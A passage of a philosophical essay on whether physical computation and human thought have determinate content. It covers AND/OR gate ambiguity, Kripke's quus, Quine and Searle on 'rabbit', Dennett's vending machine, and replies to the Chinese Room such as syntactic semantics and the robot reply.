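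Preston nevertheless thinks Searle was right about something important. At the lowest level of a digital computer, someone must have assigned 0 to one kind of electrical state and 1 to another, and they could just as well have done the reverse. He compares this to money. The same piece of paper might be worth one dollar in one country and five pounds in another. Its value in each country would be objective, but it would depend on what some official had decided.

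"Syntax" seems to cover two different things. A device's states have shapes and cause one another in certain patterns, whether or not anyone observes them. The states also count as 0s and 1s, but that may depend on how those digits are assigned to them.

### A gate that computes two functions

The counterfactual requirement doesn't determine which assignment is correct. Fresco and colleagues give the example of an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. A voltage between 1.0 and 1.5 volts is high, and one between 0.2 and 0.7 volts is low. The output is high only when both inputs are high. They trace the idea to the engineer Ralph Slutz in about 1950.

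| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

On the first assignment, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. On the second, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. Suppose a restaurant uses this gate to track an order for a hamburger and chips. If high means "ready", the gate computes whether both items are ready, and if low means "missing", it computes whether at least one is missing.

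Unlike the labels on the wall, both descriptions of the gate support counterfactuals. The table gives the gate's output for every pair of inputs, including pairs it never receives, and both descriptions match all four rows. So even if the wall cannot run WordStar, there is still no fact about whether this gate, taken by itself, computes AND or OR.

Some gates compute the same function whichever voltage counts as 1. A NOT gate, for example, turns high into low and low into high, so it computes NOT either way. But such gates become rare as the number of inputs grows. With *n* inputs, a truth table has 2^*n* rows, and each row can end in 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^*n*) possible functions. A function stays the same when 0s and 1s are exchanged only if opposite rows, such as 0, 1 and 1, 0, have opposite outputs. The output for one row in each pair therefore determines the other, so only 2^(2^(*n*−1))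 functions stay the same. That is 4 out of 16 functions with two inputs, but only one in 65,536 with five.

Fresco and colleagues use this result against the suggestion that only small and uninteresting systems are indeterminate. The result shifts the burden of proof, but it gives every possible function equal weight, and we don't know whether the functions that interest psychologists are typical.

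The same ambiguity arises in arithmetic. Suppose a box adds numbers, so it produces 3 when given 1 and 2. If we read each number as an exponent of 2, the inputs stand for 2 and 4, the output stands for 8, and the box has multiplied. Slide rules worked this way, letting users multiply numbers by adding lengths. Fresco and colleagues argue that a neuron that helps locusts escape approaching objects can also be described as either adding or multiplying.

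### More than one pattern

The AND and OR case might not worry a computationalist much, because exchanging the labels doesn't change the pattern of causes, and perhaps only that pattern matters for having a mind. However, *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, by Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, describes a device whose causal pattern itself depends on how we group its physical states.

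Their device handles three ranges of voltage: 0–3, 4–6 and 7–10. It produces 7–10 volts if exactly one of its two inputs is in the top range, 0–3 volts if both inputs are in the bottom range, and 4–6 volts otherwise. If we count only the top range as 1, the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, which is exclusive OR. If we count the middle range as 1 too, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, which is ordinary OR. These functions have different structures, and no swap of 0s and 1s will turn one into the other.

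Chalmers reportedly accepts that some systems perform more than one computation and doesn't find this alarming. That is reasonable, since a system can have two patterns at once, just as a tablecloth can have both stripes and squares. But it is harder to accept if each pattern is supposed to be enough for a mind. Shagrir argues that the theories designed to keep walls from computing everything still allow one system to implement several *complex* automata at once. If two of these automata were each enough for a mind, a single brain might contain two thinkers. Block proposed the same for the operator who memorises the program, but here nobody would be following any rules.

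### What might decide between them

Most of the recent debate is about what, if anything, makes one computation the one a device performs. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir connects two touch sensors and a robot arm to a gate whose output is high whenever at least one input is high. In one arrangement, pressing a sensor sends a high voltage and the arm responds to a high output, so pressing either sensor moves it. In the other, pressing a sensor sends a low voltage and the arm responds to a low output, so both sensors must be pressed. To explain the arm's movements, we would say that the gate computes OR in the first arrangement and AND in the second, though it is the same gate.

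Shagrir thinks the difference comes from what the voltages represent. In the first arrangement a high voltage represents pressure, and in the second a low one does. Frances Egan, whose book he was discussing, disagrees. She says in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the relevant facts are causal facts about which voltages reach the gate and how it responds. We can describe these voltages as representing pressure, but the description doesn't explain the arm's movement.

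Egan seems right that we can explain what the arm does without mentioning representation. But this may not settle whether the gate computes AND or OR, because we could give her entire causal explanation in terms of high and low voltages, without mentioning either function.

The disagreement matters to computationalists. If Shagrir is right, they can't use computation to explain what our thoughts are about without circularity, because what the states are about helps determine which computation is taking place. Egan's account avoids the circularity, but it depends on sensors and an arm outside the gate. We could treat the gate, sensors and arm as one larger system, but, as Shagrir notes, the same question then arises about that system.

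In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf instead appeal, when necessary, to a system's functions in its wider environment. Some philosophers make the answer depend on the perspective of whoever is explaining the system, which comes close to Searle's claim that computation depends on an observer. Joe Dewhurst identifies computations by physical properties, such as voltages. But Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND-gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions. Supporters of strong AI could hardly accept that, since their view requires that brains and computers can run the same program.

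Fresco, Copeland and Wolf don't see indeterminacy as a problem. They suggest that the brain may even benefit from it, by using one structure for several tasks. This might well be true of locusts, but it doesn't help explain how a person can think that a meal includes soup *and* salad, if all we know about her brain is a pattern that would serve equally well for "or".

### Plus and quus

So far the examples have involved two descriptions of behaviour that we can observe in full. Kripke raised a further problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which begins with a person doing a sum. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic then says that, given what you meant by "plus" in the past, you should have answered 5. He claims that you meant *quus*, which he defines like this:

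- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57;
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

All of your earlier answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. If you protest that you were following a rule for counting two piles of stones together, the sceptic can reply that by "count" you meant something that also goes differently for large piles. Having done harder sums wouldn't help either. Parikh puts the limit at 750, and observes that a sceptic can always raise it to fit whatever you have said or done so far. Sprevak (2008) notes in *Kripke’s paradox and the Church–Turing thesis* that the paradox applies to any other word as well as to "plus".

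One reply to this sceptic is that we could open the machine up and see how it works. If it adds digits column by column, carries, and never checks whether a number has reached 57, then surely it is adding. This is a good answer to quus as Kripke defined it, and it shows why the steps inside a machine matter as well as its answers.

Kripke argued that this indeterminacy applies to machines too, though. One problem is that a physical machine is finite, whereas addition covers infinitely many pairs of numbers. Take an adding circuit that can store whole numbers only up to 255, and starts again from 0 when it passes that limit. Given 200 and 100, it produces 44. We could describe it as computing addition and running out of room, or as correctly computing a different function, in which 200 and 100 make 44. Both descriptions fit every step the circuit takes, and programmers use such circuits in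 both ways. Saying that it *would* give 300 if it had more memory assumes that we should extend it as an adder.

Machines also break down. If a gear slips in a calculator and it displays 5 for 68 + 57, we say that it has made a mistake. Kripke pointed out that we can't learn this from the calculator's physics. Considered only as a physical object, it has done what an object in that condition does. We count the slip as a malfunction because the designer meant the calculator to add, and a designer who wanted it to compute quus might have wanted the gear to slip. Dennett remarked, in a passage that Fresco and colleagues quote, that for a brain there is "no Designer to interview". Perhaps evolution can take the designer's place, but then what a brain computes depends on its ancestors as well as on its physics.

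Computationalists can fall back on finite processes instead of functions, and say that a mind depends on the steps a brain actually goes through, or would go through, whether or not we call these steps addition. This might save the claim that brains run programs, but it gives up the idea that the program explains why someone means *plus*.

### False, or without a clear sense?

Searle drew a stronger conclusion from his later argument than from the Chinese Room, which was supposed to show that computation isn't sufficient for thought. The later argument was supposed to show that it can't be necessary either. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that the question of whether brains are intrinsically computers had not yet been given a clear sense. If so, computationalism, as Preston puts it, "doesn’t even succeed in being false". Searle allowed that someone might still give the question a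 clear sense.

These conclusions fit together badly. If it makes no clear sense to say that something runs a program, then it makes no clear sense to say that whatever runs the right program understands Chinese, and no story could show that claim to be false. But there is a way to use the later argument to show that strong AI is false:

1. Whether something runs a given program depends on what somebody has assigned to its states.
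2. Whether something is thinking about hamburgers does not depend on this.
3. Therefore running a program is not what thinking about hamburgers consists in.

If running the right program were all there is to thinking, engineers could give a machine thoughts, or take them away, just by changing which voltages they called 1, which is hard to believe. This argument doesn't depend on the room, the operator or any opinion about who understands Chinese.

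Step 2 follows from the intrinsic-content view, so Dennett would reject it, but most computationalists could accept it. They have a better reason to reject step 1, because they can say that running a program, in the sense that matters to minds, is having a certain causal pattern, which nobody needs to assign. Preston himself says that it makes no difference which voltage we call 1. If that's right, it would be odd for someone's mind to depend on that choice. Strong AI is then the reasonably clear claim that whatever has the right causal pattern thereby understands. Someone would still have to say how finely to group the physical states, but needing more precision doesn't make the claim senseless.

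Searle's later argument has no force against this version, so he would need the room again, or some other reason to think that a causal pattern isn't enough. The room suits this purpose well because its operator consciously follows the steps of a program, and Searle said in his 1990 address that in such cases the program really is intrinsic to what is going on. So if anything runs a program for Chinese, the operator does, and Searle could say this without first settling what it is for a brain or a laptop to compute. But he would again be relying on the judgement that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and the essentialist reply would still apply to that judgement.

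This supports Wakefield's version of the argument more strongly. A computationalist who says that only the causal pattern matters no longer relies on labels, but the pattern alone doesn't settle whether a high voltage stands for truth or falsehood, or whether a box is adding or multiplying. The permutation argument left open which objects a program's symbols refer to, and the gate also leaves open whether two of those symbols are joined by "and" or by "or".

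## Is human thought determinate in content?

Wakefield's rebuilt argument depends on a contrast between programs, which leave open what their symbols mean, and people, whose thoughts supposedly have definite contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he finds a "pernicious indeterminacy" in computational accounts of meaning. But if the customer's thoughts about her lunch are as indeterminate as a program's symbols, the indeterminacy is not a flaw in those accounts, because it matches how she thinks.

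### What Searle means by "rabbit"

Searle defended the definiteness of thought in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person*, his 1987 article against Quine. He started from the only evidence Quine allows, which is the patterns of stimulation at a speaker's nerve endings and the sounds she is disposed to make in response. On Quine's view, no thoughts or inner meanings connect the two. Searle thought it obvious that he meant "rabbit" and not "undetached rabbit part". He concluded that Quine, by denying any fact about this, had unintentionally reduced behaviourism to absurdity. Wakefield's argument relies on a similar claim about definite thoughts, so the reasons for and against Searle's claim to know what he means also bear on Wakefield's argument.

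One of Searle's reasons is that we couldn't understand Quine's thesis if it were true. To follow the claim that no fact determines whether "rabbit" or "rabbit stage" is the correct translation, we must already recognize that the two expressions differ in meaning.

Another argument that thought is determinate uses a story about two French speakers, which the lecture handout *Objections to Quine and Davidson* (2020) retells. An English speaker says that there's a rabbit there. Henri translates this into French as a remark about a stage of a rabbit, and Pierre as a remark about a part of one. Quine had compared meaning to motion, which is always relative to a frame of reference. Searle replies that once we have said how fast a car is moving relative to the road and to a passing truck, there is nothing more to say about its speed. But after listing Henri's and Pierre's translations, we can still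 say that both are wrong.

The handout calls this example facile. We can see that Henri is wrong only because we already assume a translation of the French words for "stage" and "part", and Quine's question is what makes such translations correct. As for motion, someone who had never heard of Galileo might insist that he knows how fast he is *really* going, whatever the frame of reference. He would be as sure as Searle is, but mistaken. Searle may still be right, but his certainty can't settle whether meaning is relative in the same way.

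Searle also used his argument against Donald Davidson, who was not a behaviourist but believed that the facts about meaning must be available to observers. Davidson too concluded that reference is inscrutable, and Searle took this as a reason to reject the assumption about observers. Searle therefore objects to any account of meaning that leaves out what the speaker knows from her own case.

### What introspection can show

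Gregory, in *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, offers a different explanation of what Searle notices when he looks inward. Suppose a hunter's companion tells him to spear a couple of rabbits. He throws his spear without asking whether she wants rabbits, undetached rabbit parts or stages in the lives of rabbits. People ask what a word means only when communication breaks down, and they stop asking when it works again, without having found a definite "chunk of meaning" attached to the word.

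According to Gregory, Searle is introspecting a habit. When somebody speaks to us in English, we interpret each word by the same English word, because any other policy would be tedious. Searle is so used to taking his mother tongue at face value that he mistakes the habit for knowledge of a fact about what his words mean. To understand Quine's thesis, we only need to see that "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" play different parts in a scheme of translation. Choosing one of them affects how we translate plurals and expressions for sameness, for example. We can know this without knowing that either expression has a fixed reference.

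Gregory also objects that Searle should suspend his belief in determinate meaning while he derives an absurdity from Quine's premises. This seems wrong. I can reject a theory that implies Paris is in Spain because I know where Paris is, and I needn't forget this while I work out what the theory implies. Gregory's better point is that Searle would feel just as certain if there were no fact for him to know, so his certainty is weak evidence that there is one.

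The permutation argument strengthens this point. Searle is certain that the sentence "By 'rabbit' I refer to rabbits, not to rabbit parts" is true. A permutation changes what "rabbit" refers to, but it also changes what "rabbit part" and "refer" apply to, so the sentence stays true. Searle's certainty therefore doesn't favour the standard interpretation over the permuted one, even if he is right.

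One defence of Quine distinguishes immanent from transcendent indeterminacy. On a natural reading, immanent questions arise within a language and transcendent ones arise between languages. Within English, it's trivial that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, and Searle knows this. Whether a word in another language means the same as "rabbit" is a transcendent question, and there might be no fact of the matter. Similarly, according to the handout, "rabbit" and "rabbit part" differ in meaning, but only in English. If Quine's thesis is only about transcendent questions, it can be true even if Searle knows what he means.

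This reconciliation gives Searle less than he wanted. Someone could learn that "rabbit" refers to rabbits without knowing what a rabbit is, and Searle thought he knew more than that. The operator could likewise learn that each Chinese symbol refers to whatever it refers to and still not know which one was about hamburgers.

It also falls short of what Quine claimed, since he held that radical translation "begins at home". Hossein Khani's *Quine and First-Person Authority* quotes Quine's example of how indeterminacy could arise in our own language. Given two rival manuals for translating between English and the language of the jungle, we can translate an English sentence into the jungle language with one manual and back into English with the other. The resulting sentence may mean something quite different from the original, although both manuals fit all the facts.

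Searle's best answer to the permutation argument would be that he knows his thoughts as well as his sentences. When he sees a rabbit and thinks about it, he isn't consulting a manual. Whether this answer succeeds depends on what thoughts have that sentences lack.

### Authority about one's own meaning

If I say that by "rabbit" I mean rabbits, people take my word for it, but they might ask a linguist for evidence if she said the same about somebody else. Any plausible account of meaning has to explain this difference. The philosopher Simon Blackburn thought Quine's account couldn't, and wrote in 1984 that for him and his fellow speakers there was "no shadow of indeterminacy to be seen."

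Hossein Khani thinks Blackburn and Searle both misunderstand what Quine would have to give up. If a linguist's own words have determinate meanings, so do the words of the people she is studying, since they too are speaking their own language. There would then be a fact about what "gavagai" means, and the translation would be merely underdetermined, not indeterminate. Hossein Khani also argues that Quine couldn't drop his behaviourism and leave the rest of his philosophy as it was, because his behaviourism follows from his physicalism, the view that nothing happens without some physical change. Quine also thought we can't speak of meanings unless we can say when two expressions have the same meaning, that is, when one correctly translates the other.

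These objections show that Quine couldn't accept Searle's solution, but Searle was trying to show that some of Quine's assumptions are false. Pointing out that those assumptions belong together isn't enough to defend them.

Hossein Khani's positive proposal is a more serious challenge to Searle, because it explains our authority about what we mean without any determinate meanings for us to know. He takes it from P. F. Strawson, who noted in 1959 that we apply some predicates to other people on the basis of what they do, but to ourselves without observing anything. "Is in pain" and "means that" are both predicates of this kind. A child learning "means that" has to learn both uses. A competent speaker must therefore be able to say what they mean without evidence, and having others normally accept what they say is part of belonging to a community of speakers.

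Davidson objected that it would be strange to trust claims made without evidence more than claims made with it. Hossein Khani answers that nobody prefers them *because* they lack evidence, and that we have learned to use the same words in two ways. This describes our practice accurately, but Davidson wanted to know why the practice works so well. If I say what I mean by "bank", what I go on to say about rivers or money will almost always fit. Strawson's account doesn't explain this. The explanation may not need meanings precise enough to distinguish a rabbit from its undetached parts, since I can reliably say which sort of bank I have in mind even if nothing settles which of those I mean by "rabbit".

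### A vending machine in Panama

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) denies that there is any deep fact about meaning for Searle to know. His main example is a soft-drink machine that accepts US quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a state Dennett calls Q, which we might say means "US quarter here now". Some metal slugs also put the machine into Q, and we call these cases mistakes. But nothing in the machine's mechanism makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters-or-slugs. It counts as a quarter detector because its designers and owners want it to accept quarters.

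Suppose someone ships the vending machine to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas. A coin dealer told Dennett that American mints struck these coins on US quarter stock, and that vending machines couldn't distinguish the ones minted between 1966 and 1984 from quarters. The machine works exactly as before, but its state now means "quarter-balboa here now", and a US quarter counts as a slug.

The meaning of the machine's state is harder to determine when the first Panamanian coin goes in. Dennett says that if the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, the state already means "quarter-balboa". If the machine arrived by accident, its state means nothing until somebody puts the machine to use. When the facts about selection and use support two answers equally well, no further fact determines which is right.

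Few people object to this when it is applied to vending machines, and Searle and Fodor could agree that the machine's intentionality is derived. More controversially, Dennett claims that the same rules apply to us. He imagines a man, Jones, who goes from Earth to a planet with "schmorses", animals that only a trained biologist could distinguish from horses. When Jones looks at one, does he wrongly believe that he sees a horse, or rightly believe that he sees a schmorse? Anyone who is sure that there must be an answer, however hard it is to find, believes in original intentionality, which Dennett rejects.

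He also imagines people who use the word "glug" for an explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. When they come across acetylene, they call it "glug" too. Whether they are mistaken depends on whether "glug" meant methane or any gas made of hydrogen and carbon. They knew no chemistry, and nothing they had said or done distinguished between the two. It seems quite plausible that there was no fact about which they meant. If so, at least some human thoughts are indeterminate in some respects.

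To persuade those who still think people are special, Dennett tells a story about a robot. You want to live until the year 2401, so you build a robot to protect you while you hibernate. It must find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots, so you let it make its own plans. If no artefact has original intentionality, the robot's plans and beliefs have only the intentionality they derive from your purposes. But Dennett cites Richard Dawkins's view that we are in much the same position, because natural selection built us as survival machines for our genes. Our intentionality would then be derived too. Unlike the robot, we couldn't ask our designer what it intended, because natural selection has no mind.

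The word "derived" seems to change its meaning in Dennett's argument. The word "hamburger" on a menu derives its meaning from people who think about hamburgers. Natural selection doesn't think about anything, so our thoughts can't derive their meaning from it in the same way. It may have produced creatures whose thoughts are about things in their own right, just as it produced creatures whose stomachs digest food in their own right. Searle could accept this version of evolution. Dennett's story does show that a history of selection may be part of what makes a state mean one thing rather than another, but there could still be a fact about what it means.

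Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks Dennett should keep his view separate from Quine's. He says that Quine's thesis has almost nothing to do with Dennett's serious interests, and that by adopting it Dennett acquires Quine's opponents in addition to his own. This seems to be good advice, since one can believe that nothing settles what "glug" meant without believing the same about whether the hunter was after rabbits.

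If Dennett is right, the contrast between people and programs disappears, at least in the form that Searle gave it. The customer's thoughts are about her hamburger in the same way that the machine's state is about quarters, though hers are far more complicated. In both cases we find the content by asking what the states are for and which interpretation makes best sense of them, and there is no deeper fact about what the content is. Since all intentionality would then be derived, Searle couldn't object that a computer's intentionality is only derived.

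This helps computationalism less than one might expect. Moving the vending machine to Panama changes what its state means without changing anything inside it. If the machine ran a program, the program would be the same in both countries. So Dennett's own example suggests that running a program doesn't determine what a system's states mean. He treats people the same way, denying that anything inside a person determines what their states mean.

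### Whether experience settles it

Some philosophers think that conscious experience does settle what the content of a thought is. Horgan and Tienson (2002) argue that how our mental states feel is enough to give many of them their contents. They oppose a common picture of the mind as having two independent sides, on which pains and itches feel like something but aren't about anything, whereas beliefs are about things but have no feeling essential to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* describes the general theory, on which some states that are about things consist in experiences and the others are related to experiences in some important way. Brian Loar held a similar view. According to Wilson's *Intentionality and Phenomenology* (2003), he thought that the intentionality we get from experience is more fundamental than the ordinary kind, which depends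 partly on our surroundings.

Searle influenced this school through his view that states with original intentionality must at least be capable of becoming conscious. The link between experience and content also explains why Horgan draws a lesson about experience from the Chinese room. The operator experiences understanding when he reads the English stories, but only experiences seeing shapes when he handles the Chinese ones. If experience gives thoughts their content, this difference explains why he understands only the English stories.

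Thoughts seem to feel like something. "The chicken is ready to eat" could be about a hungry bird or about dinner. When we switch from one reading to the other, the words stay the same, but something changes in our minds. A supporter of phenomenal intentionality can say that thinking that rabbits have tails differs in a similar way from thinking that certain collections of rabbit parts include tails. If these thoughts feel different, we can tell which of them we are having, as Searle claimed.

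But experience may not distinguish thoughts about rabbits from thoughts about rabbit parts. Looking at a rabbit doesn't help, because whoever sees a rabbit also sees undetached parts of it. Saying "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" to oneself produces different experiences, but this may be because the second phrase is longer and more peculiar. Even if the thoughts themselves feel different, we need a reason why the feeling that goes with "rabbit" makes a thought about whole rabbits and not about their parts. If feelings are like words in this respect, we could reassign their contents just as we reassigned the reference of "Lunch".

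Bailey and Richards (2013) make the related objection that experience can determine content only if the two vary together in the right way, which they argue Horgan and his colleagues haven't shown. They also doubt that experiences match contents in the way needed to fix a thought's truth conditions. Putnam's Twin Earth supports this doubt, since people on the two planets could have exactly similar experiences while thinking about different liquids. Likewise, no feeling I have when I add small numbers seems to contain the answers to all the sums I have never done, so it's unclear how such a feeling could rule out my meaning quus.

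The natural reply is that experiences, unlike words, don't need anyone to interpret them. Having a certain experience just *is* thinking of a rabbit. This may be true, but a computationalist also says that being in a certain computational state just is believing something about a hamburger. Wakefield's supporters don't accept that claim without further argument, so they can't fairly accept Horgan's without it either.

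Experience better supports coarser distinctions. The customer can smell the hamburger, wants to eat it and imagines how it will taste. It is very hard to believe that someone having all these experiences could be thinking about a slip of paper. But if ruling out the slip of paper requires experience, the argument against strong AI also needs the premise that running a program doesn't guarantee consciousness. Wakefield's argument doesn't include this premise, and Searle's critics would want it defended without appeal to how the room seems to us.

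### Brains are physical too

The human brain is a physical system, which raises an awkward question for anyone who uses indeterminacy against programs. In Wakefield's argument we can replace the computational facts about the customer with *all* the physical facts about her brain:

1. If her thoughts are nothing over and above what happens in her brain, the physical facts about her brain settle what they are about.
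2. These facts fit incompatible assignments of content.
3. Her thoughts have definite contents.
4. Therefore her thoughts are something over and above what happens in her brain.

Quine would accept the second step, and the permutation argument seems to support it. Even if we list every cell and chemical in the customer's head, we can still assign hamburgers or the moon to the same states. So if the argument refutes computationalism, it also seems to refute Searle's view that thinking is something brains do, and he can't welcome that.

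Searle can reply that a program describes only part of what is true of a brain. A floor plan doesn't determine the colour of the front door, but the actual house has a door of a particular colour. Likewise, a brain's thoughts might have determinate content even if the program it runs doesn't determine that content, because the brain has properties that the program leaves out. Searle called these properties the brain's causal powers, and held that its lower-level processes cause conscious states, which are themselves higher-level features of the brain.

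This reply shows that Wakefield's conclusion about programs doesn't automatically extend to brains. But although we know how paint gives a door a colour that the floor plan doesn't specify, nobody knows how a fact about brain chemistry could make a thought be about a hamburger rather than the moon. The philosopher Margaret Boden wrote in 1988 that biochemistry matters to psychology only for the information-carrying functions it supports. If she is right, the properties that a program leaves out won't explain how thoughts get determinate content.

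Searle might say that we can know *that* something works before we know how. People knew that willow bark relieved pain long before they had heard of salicylates. Similarly, he might argue, human thoughts are determinate and brains produce them, so some property of the brain must make them determinate. This inference is reasonable if we accept its premises. But a computationalist can argue in the same way that human thoughts are determinate and consist in running a program, so the program must somehow settle their contents. If the permutation argument refutes the computationalist's argument, it is hard to see why it doesn't also refute Searle's, as long as he appeals only to facts inside the head.

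In "Immaterial Aspects of Thought" (1992), the American philosopher James Ross argued that some human thinking is determinate in a way that no physical process can be, and so is not wholly physical, a conclusion Searle wanted to avoid. His examples were forms of pure reasoning, such as adding, squaring a number and drawing a valid inference. Whatever a machine or a brain does, its physical states will fit more than one function, as the examples of plus and quus suggest. But Ross thought that a person who adds is really adding, not just doing something that has matched addition so far.

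He argued that if we deny this, we must accept that nobody ever definitely reasons in a valid form, and so all our reasoning, including the reasoning that led to the denial, only imitates valid reasoning. This would be a serious problem for someone who thought that nothing settles whether we mean "and" or "or". It is less serious for someone who thinks only that nothing settles what we mean by "plus" for numbers too long to write down, because she can still follow a short proof and see that its conclusion is true if its premises are.

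Searle and Ross agree that people have determinate thoughts and that running a program isn't enough to have them. They disagree about whether having a brain is enough. Ross thinks it isn't, so he has to explain how something immaterial, rather than a physical property, could fix the meaning of "plus". Kripke's sceptic considered every fact about a person's mind as well as her body and asked which of them ruled out her meaning quus, so just calling the relevant fact immaterial doesn't answer him. A critic of computationalism who is unwilling to accept Ross's conclusion could instead assume less about how determinate our thoughts are.

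### How definite our thoughts need to be

Wakefield's phrase "interestingly determinate" allows for a modest premise. If the customer is definitely thinking about a hamburger and not the moon, her program seems to leave a fact about her thoughts undetermined. Wakefield's conclusion then follows, regardless of who is right about undetached parts.

Many people who accept indeterminacy could grant this much. Dennett thinks there is no fact of the matter when two interpretations are equally well supported, but the interpretation that the customer is thinking about a hamburger is better supported than the interpretation that she is thinking about the moon. Her thoughts help her find food when she is hungry, and they have never helped her find the moon. So Dennett could accept the modest version of the determinacy premise, as long as we don't add that her thoughts have their contents intrinsically.

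Even Quine left one kind of meaning determinate. Hossein Khani explains that Quine gave each sentence a *stimulus meaning*, which consists of the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it and those that would prompt her to dissent. "That hamburger is burned" and "That moon is burned" have different stimulus meanings, although Quine would say that nothing fixes what their individual words refer to. A program that handles symbols by their shape doesn't specify which patterns of light on a person's retina lead to which symbols, so it leaves even stimulus meaning open.

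The modest premise is therefore quite secure, but it supports only a modest conclusion. Dennett and perhaps Quine rule out the moon because of how the customer's states connect with her surroundings and what she uses them for. Nothing said so far shows that a robot with eyes, a purpose and a history couldn't have such connections too. The modest premise counts against the claim that a program is enough by itself for understanding, but it leaves open whether a machine running one could understand.

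Someone who wants to exclude the robot as well needs a more demanding premise, perhaps that people definitely mean rabbits and not rabbit parts, or plus and not quus. Neither the robot's connections with its surroundings nor ours obviously settle which is meant, so the critic has to appeal to unknown powers of the brain, to experience or to something immaterial to show that we are better off than the robot.

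## Can links among symbols or to the world settle content?

To answer the indeterminacy argument, a computationalist has to say what makes a symbol stand for hamburgers rather than the moon. Some appeal to connections among a system's symbols, and others to connections between the symbols and the world. Connections to the world are more promising, but they lie outside the program.

### A place in a network

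According to *conceptual-role semantics*, a symbol gets its content from its role in a system's thinking, which consists of which symbols lead to it and which it leads to. The view works best for logical words. Suppose someone is always willing to join two sentences with a certain symbol when she accepts both, and to infer each from the result. It is natural to conclude that her symbol means "and".

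The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how links might give symbols content with a computer's symbol for "kiwi", which is linked to its symbols for "bird" and "flightless", and perhaps to pictures of typical kiwis. The symbol for "flightless" gets its content from a symbol for "not" applied to a symbol for moving through the air under one's own power. With enough links, the network becomes a kind of mental dictionary in which each entry gets its meaning from others.

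So far the "kiwi" symbol could equally well mean "penguin". We could add that kiwis live in New Zealand forests and have nostrils at the tips of their beaks, but this helps only if the symbols for "forest" and "beak" already mean something. The English labels are for the programmer. The machine would work the same way if numbers replaced them, with node 17 linked to nodes 4 and 9.

Even a big network of symbols can fit many subjects if the links between them can represent any relation. If someone removed all the names from a map of the London Underground, many Londoners would still recognise it by its pattern, because they know that the lines represent railway tracks. If the lines could represent any relation, the map would fit any collection with as many members as there are stations, since we could always define a relation that held between the right pairs. The mathematician Max Newman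 made this point against Bertrand Russell in 1928, and the permutation argument applies it to a whole language.

Conceptual-role semantics also makes it hard to say what people disagree about. If a symbol's content depends on all its links, two people with different beliefs about what kiwis eat don't have quite the same concept of a kiwi. Supporters of the theory can reply that only some links matter, but then they have to say which ones.

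### Semantics as more syntax

In *Yes, She Was!*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2010) defends *syntactic semantics*, the view that symbols are enough for meaning. He uses "syntax" for relations within a single set of marks and "semantics" for relations between two sets, such as words and their meanings. He holds that a thinker has direct access only to internal representatives of outside things. When you learn the word "tree", your brain links a pattern of neural firing for the word with another for trees as you see them. This link is semantic because it connects a word with a meaning. But both patterns belong to the same network of neurons, so the link is also syntactic. Computers can link marks to other marks, so Rapaport concludes that they can have semantics too.

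If we understand one set of marks by linking it to another, we seem to need a third set to understand the second, and so on. Rapaport answers that the process stops with marks we understand in terms of themselves, just by being able to handle them.

Rapaport doesn't think the operator could learn all about hamburgers from reading alone. The input must also include sights, textures and smells, as it did for Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer named in the paper's title. She learned what "w-a-t-e-r" meant when her teacher spelled it into one of her hands while water ran over the other. But once a camera or an eye has turned light into marks, Rapaport counts those marks as syntactic too. A critic had described a network in which "red" is linked only to symbols such as "color" and "apple". Rapaport replied that this description leaves out a link to a node for the sensation of redness.

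Searle objects that links among symbols don't reach the outside world. Rapaport replies that people can't reach it either. If meaning requires access to things as they are in themselves, he argues, people lack meaning as much as computers do.

This seems to confuse what a thought is about with whether the thinker can check it. I can think about trees even if I have no way of comparing my idea of a tree with trees themselves. If Rapaport means that thoughts are only about other marks, his view implies that the customer has never thought about her lunch. But he also says that outside objects presumably cause our internal concepts. If these causes help determine what the concepts are about, the marks alone don't settle it.

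Rapaport could give up the idea that anything settles what our thoughts refer to outside our heads. That would be consistent, but he would be rejecting the determinacy premise rather than explaining how a program could satisfy it.

### Giving the computer a body

Most of us know what hamburgers are because we have seen and eaten them, so it is natural to think that the computer in Searle's story needs experience of the world too. According to the *robot reply*, which Searle associated with Yale, a computer could understand Chinese if we put it in a robot with a television camera to see with, and arms and legs to move about, hammer nails and eat.

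Searle first observed that this reply "tacitly concedes that cognition is not solely a matter of formal symbol manipulation", because it adds causal relations with the outside world. He then argued that the addition doesn't help. He imagined the operator inside the robot in place of its computer. Some of the Chinese symbols the operator receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he sends out move its limbs, but he doesn't know this and still just matches shapes to shapes. Searle therefore concluded that the robot has no intentional states at all.

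Rapaport finds this picture of robots strange, since a camera sends its computer something more like an array of coloured dots than sentences in Chinese. This is true, but Searle can easily change the story. In a version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the camera's output reaches the operator as binary digits on a ticker tape, and he learns no more from them than he did from the Chinese.

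A better objection is that what the operator learns may be irrelevant. Suppose we ask the robot in Chinese what it sees, and it answers that it sees its old friend Shakey. If we phone the operator and ask him the same question in English, he will say he sees only the walls of his room. His answer is poor evidence of what the robot sees, just as Block thought the operator's reports were poor evidence of what the system in the original room understood. Searle's answer to the robot reply therefore depends on his answer to the systems reply.

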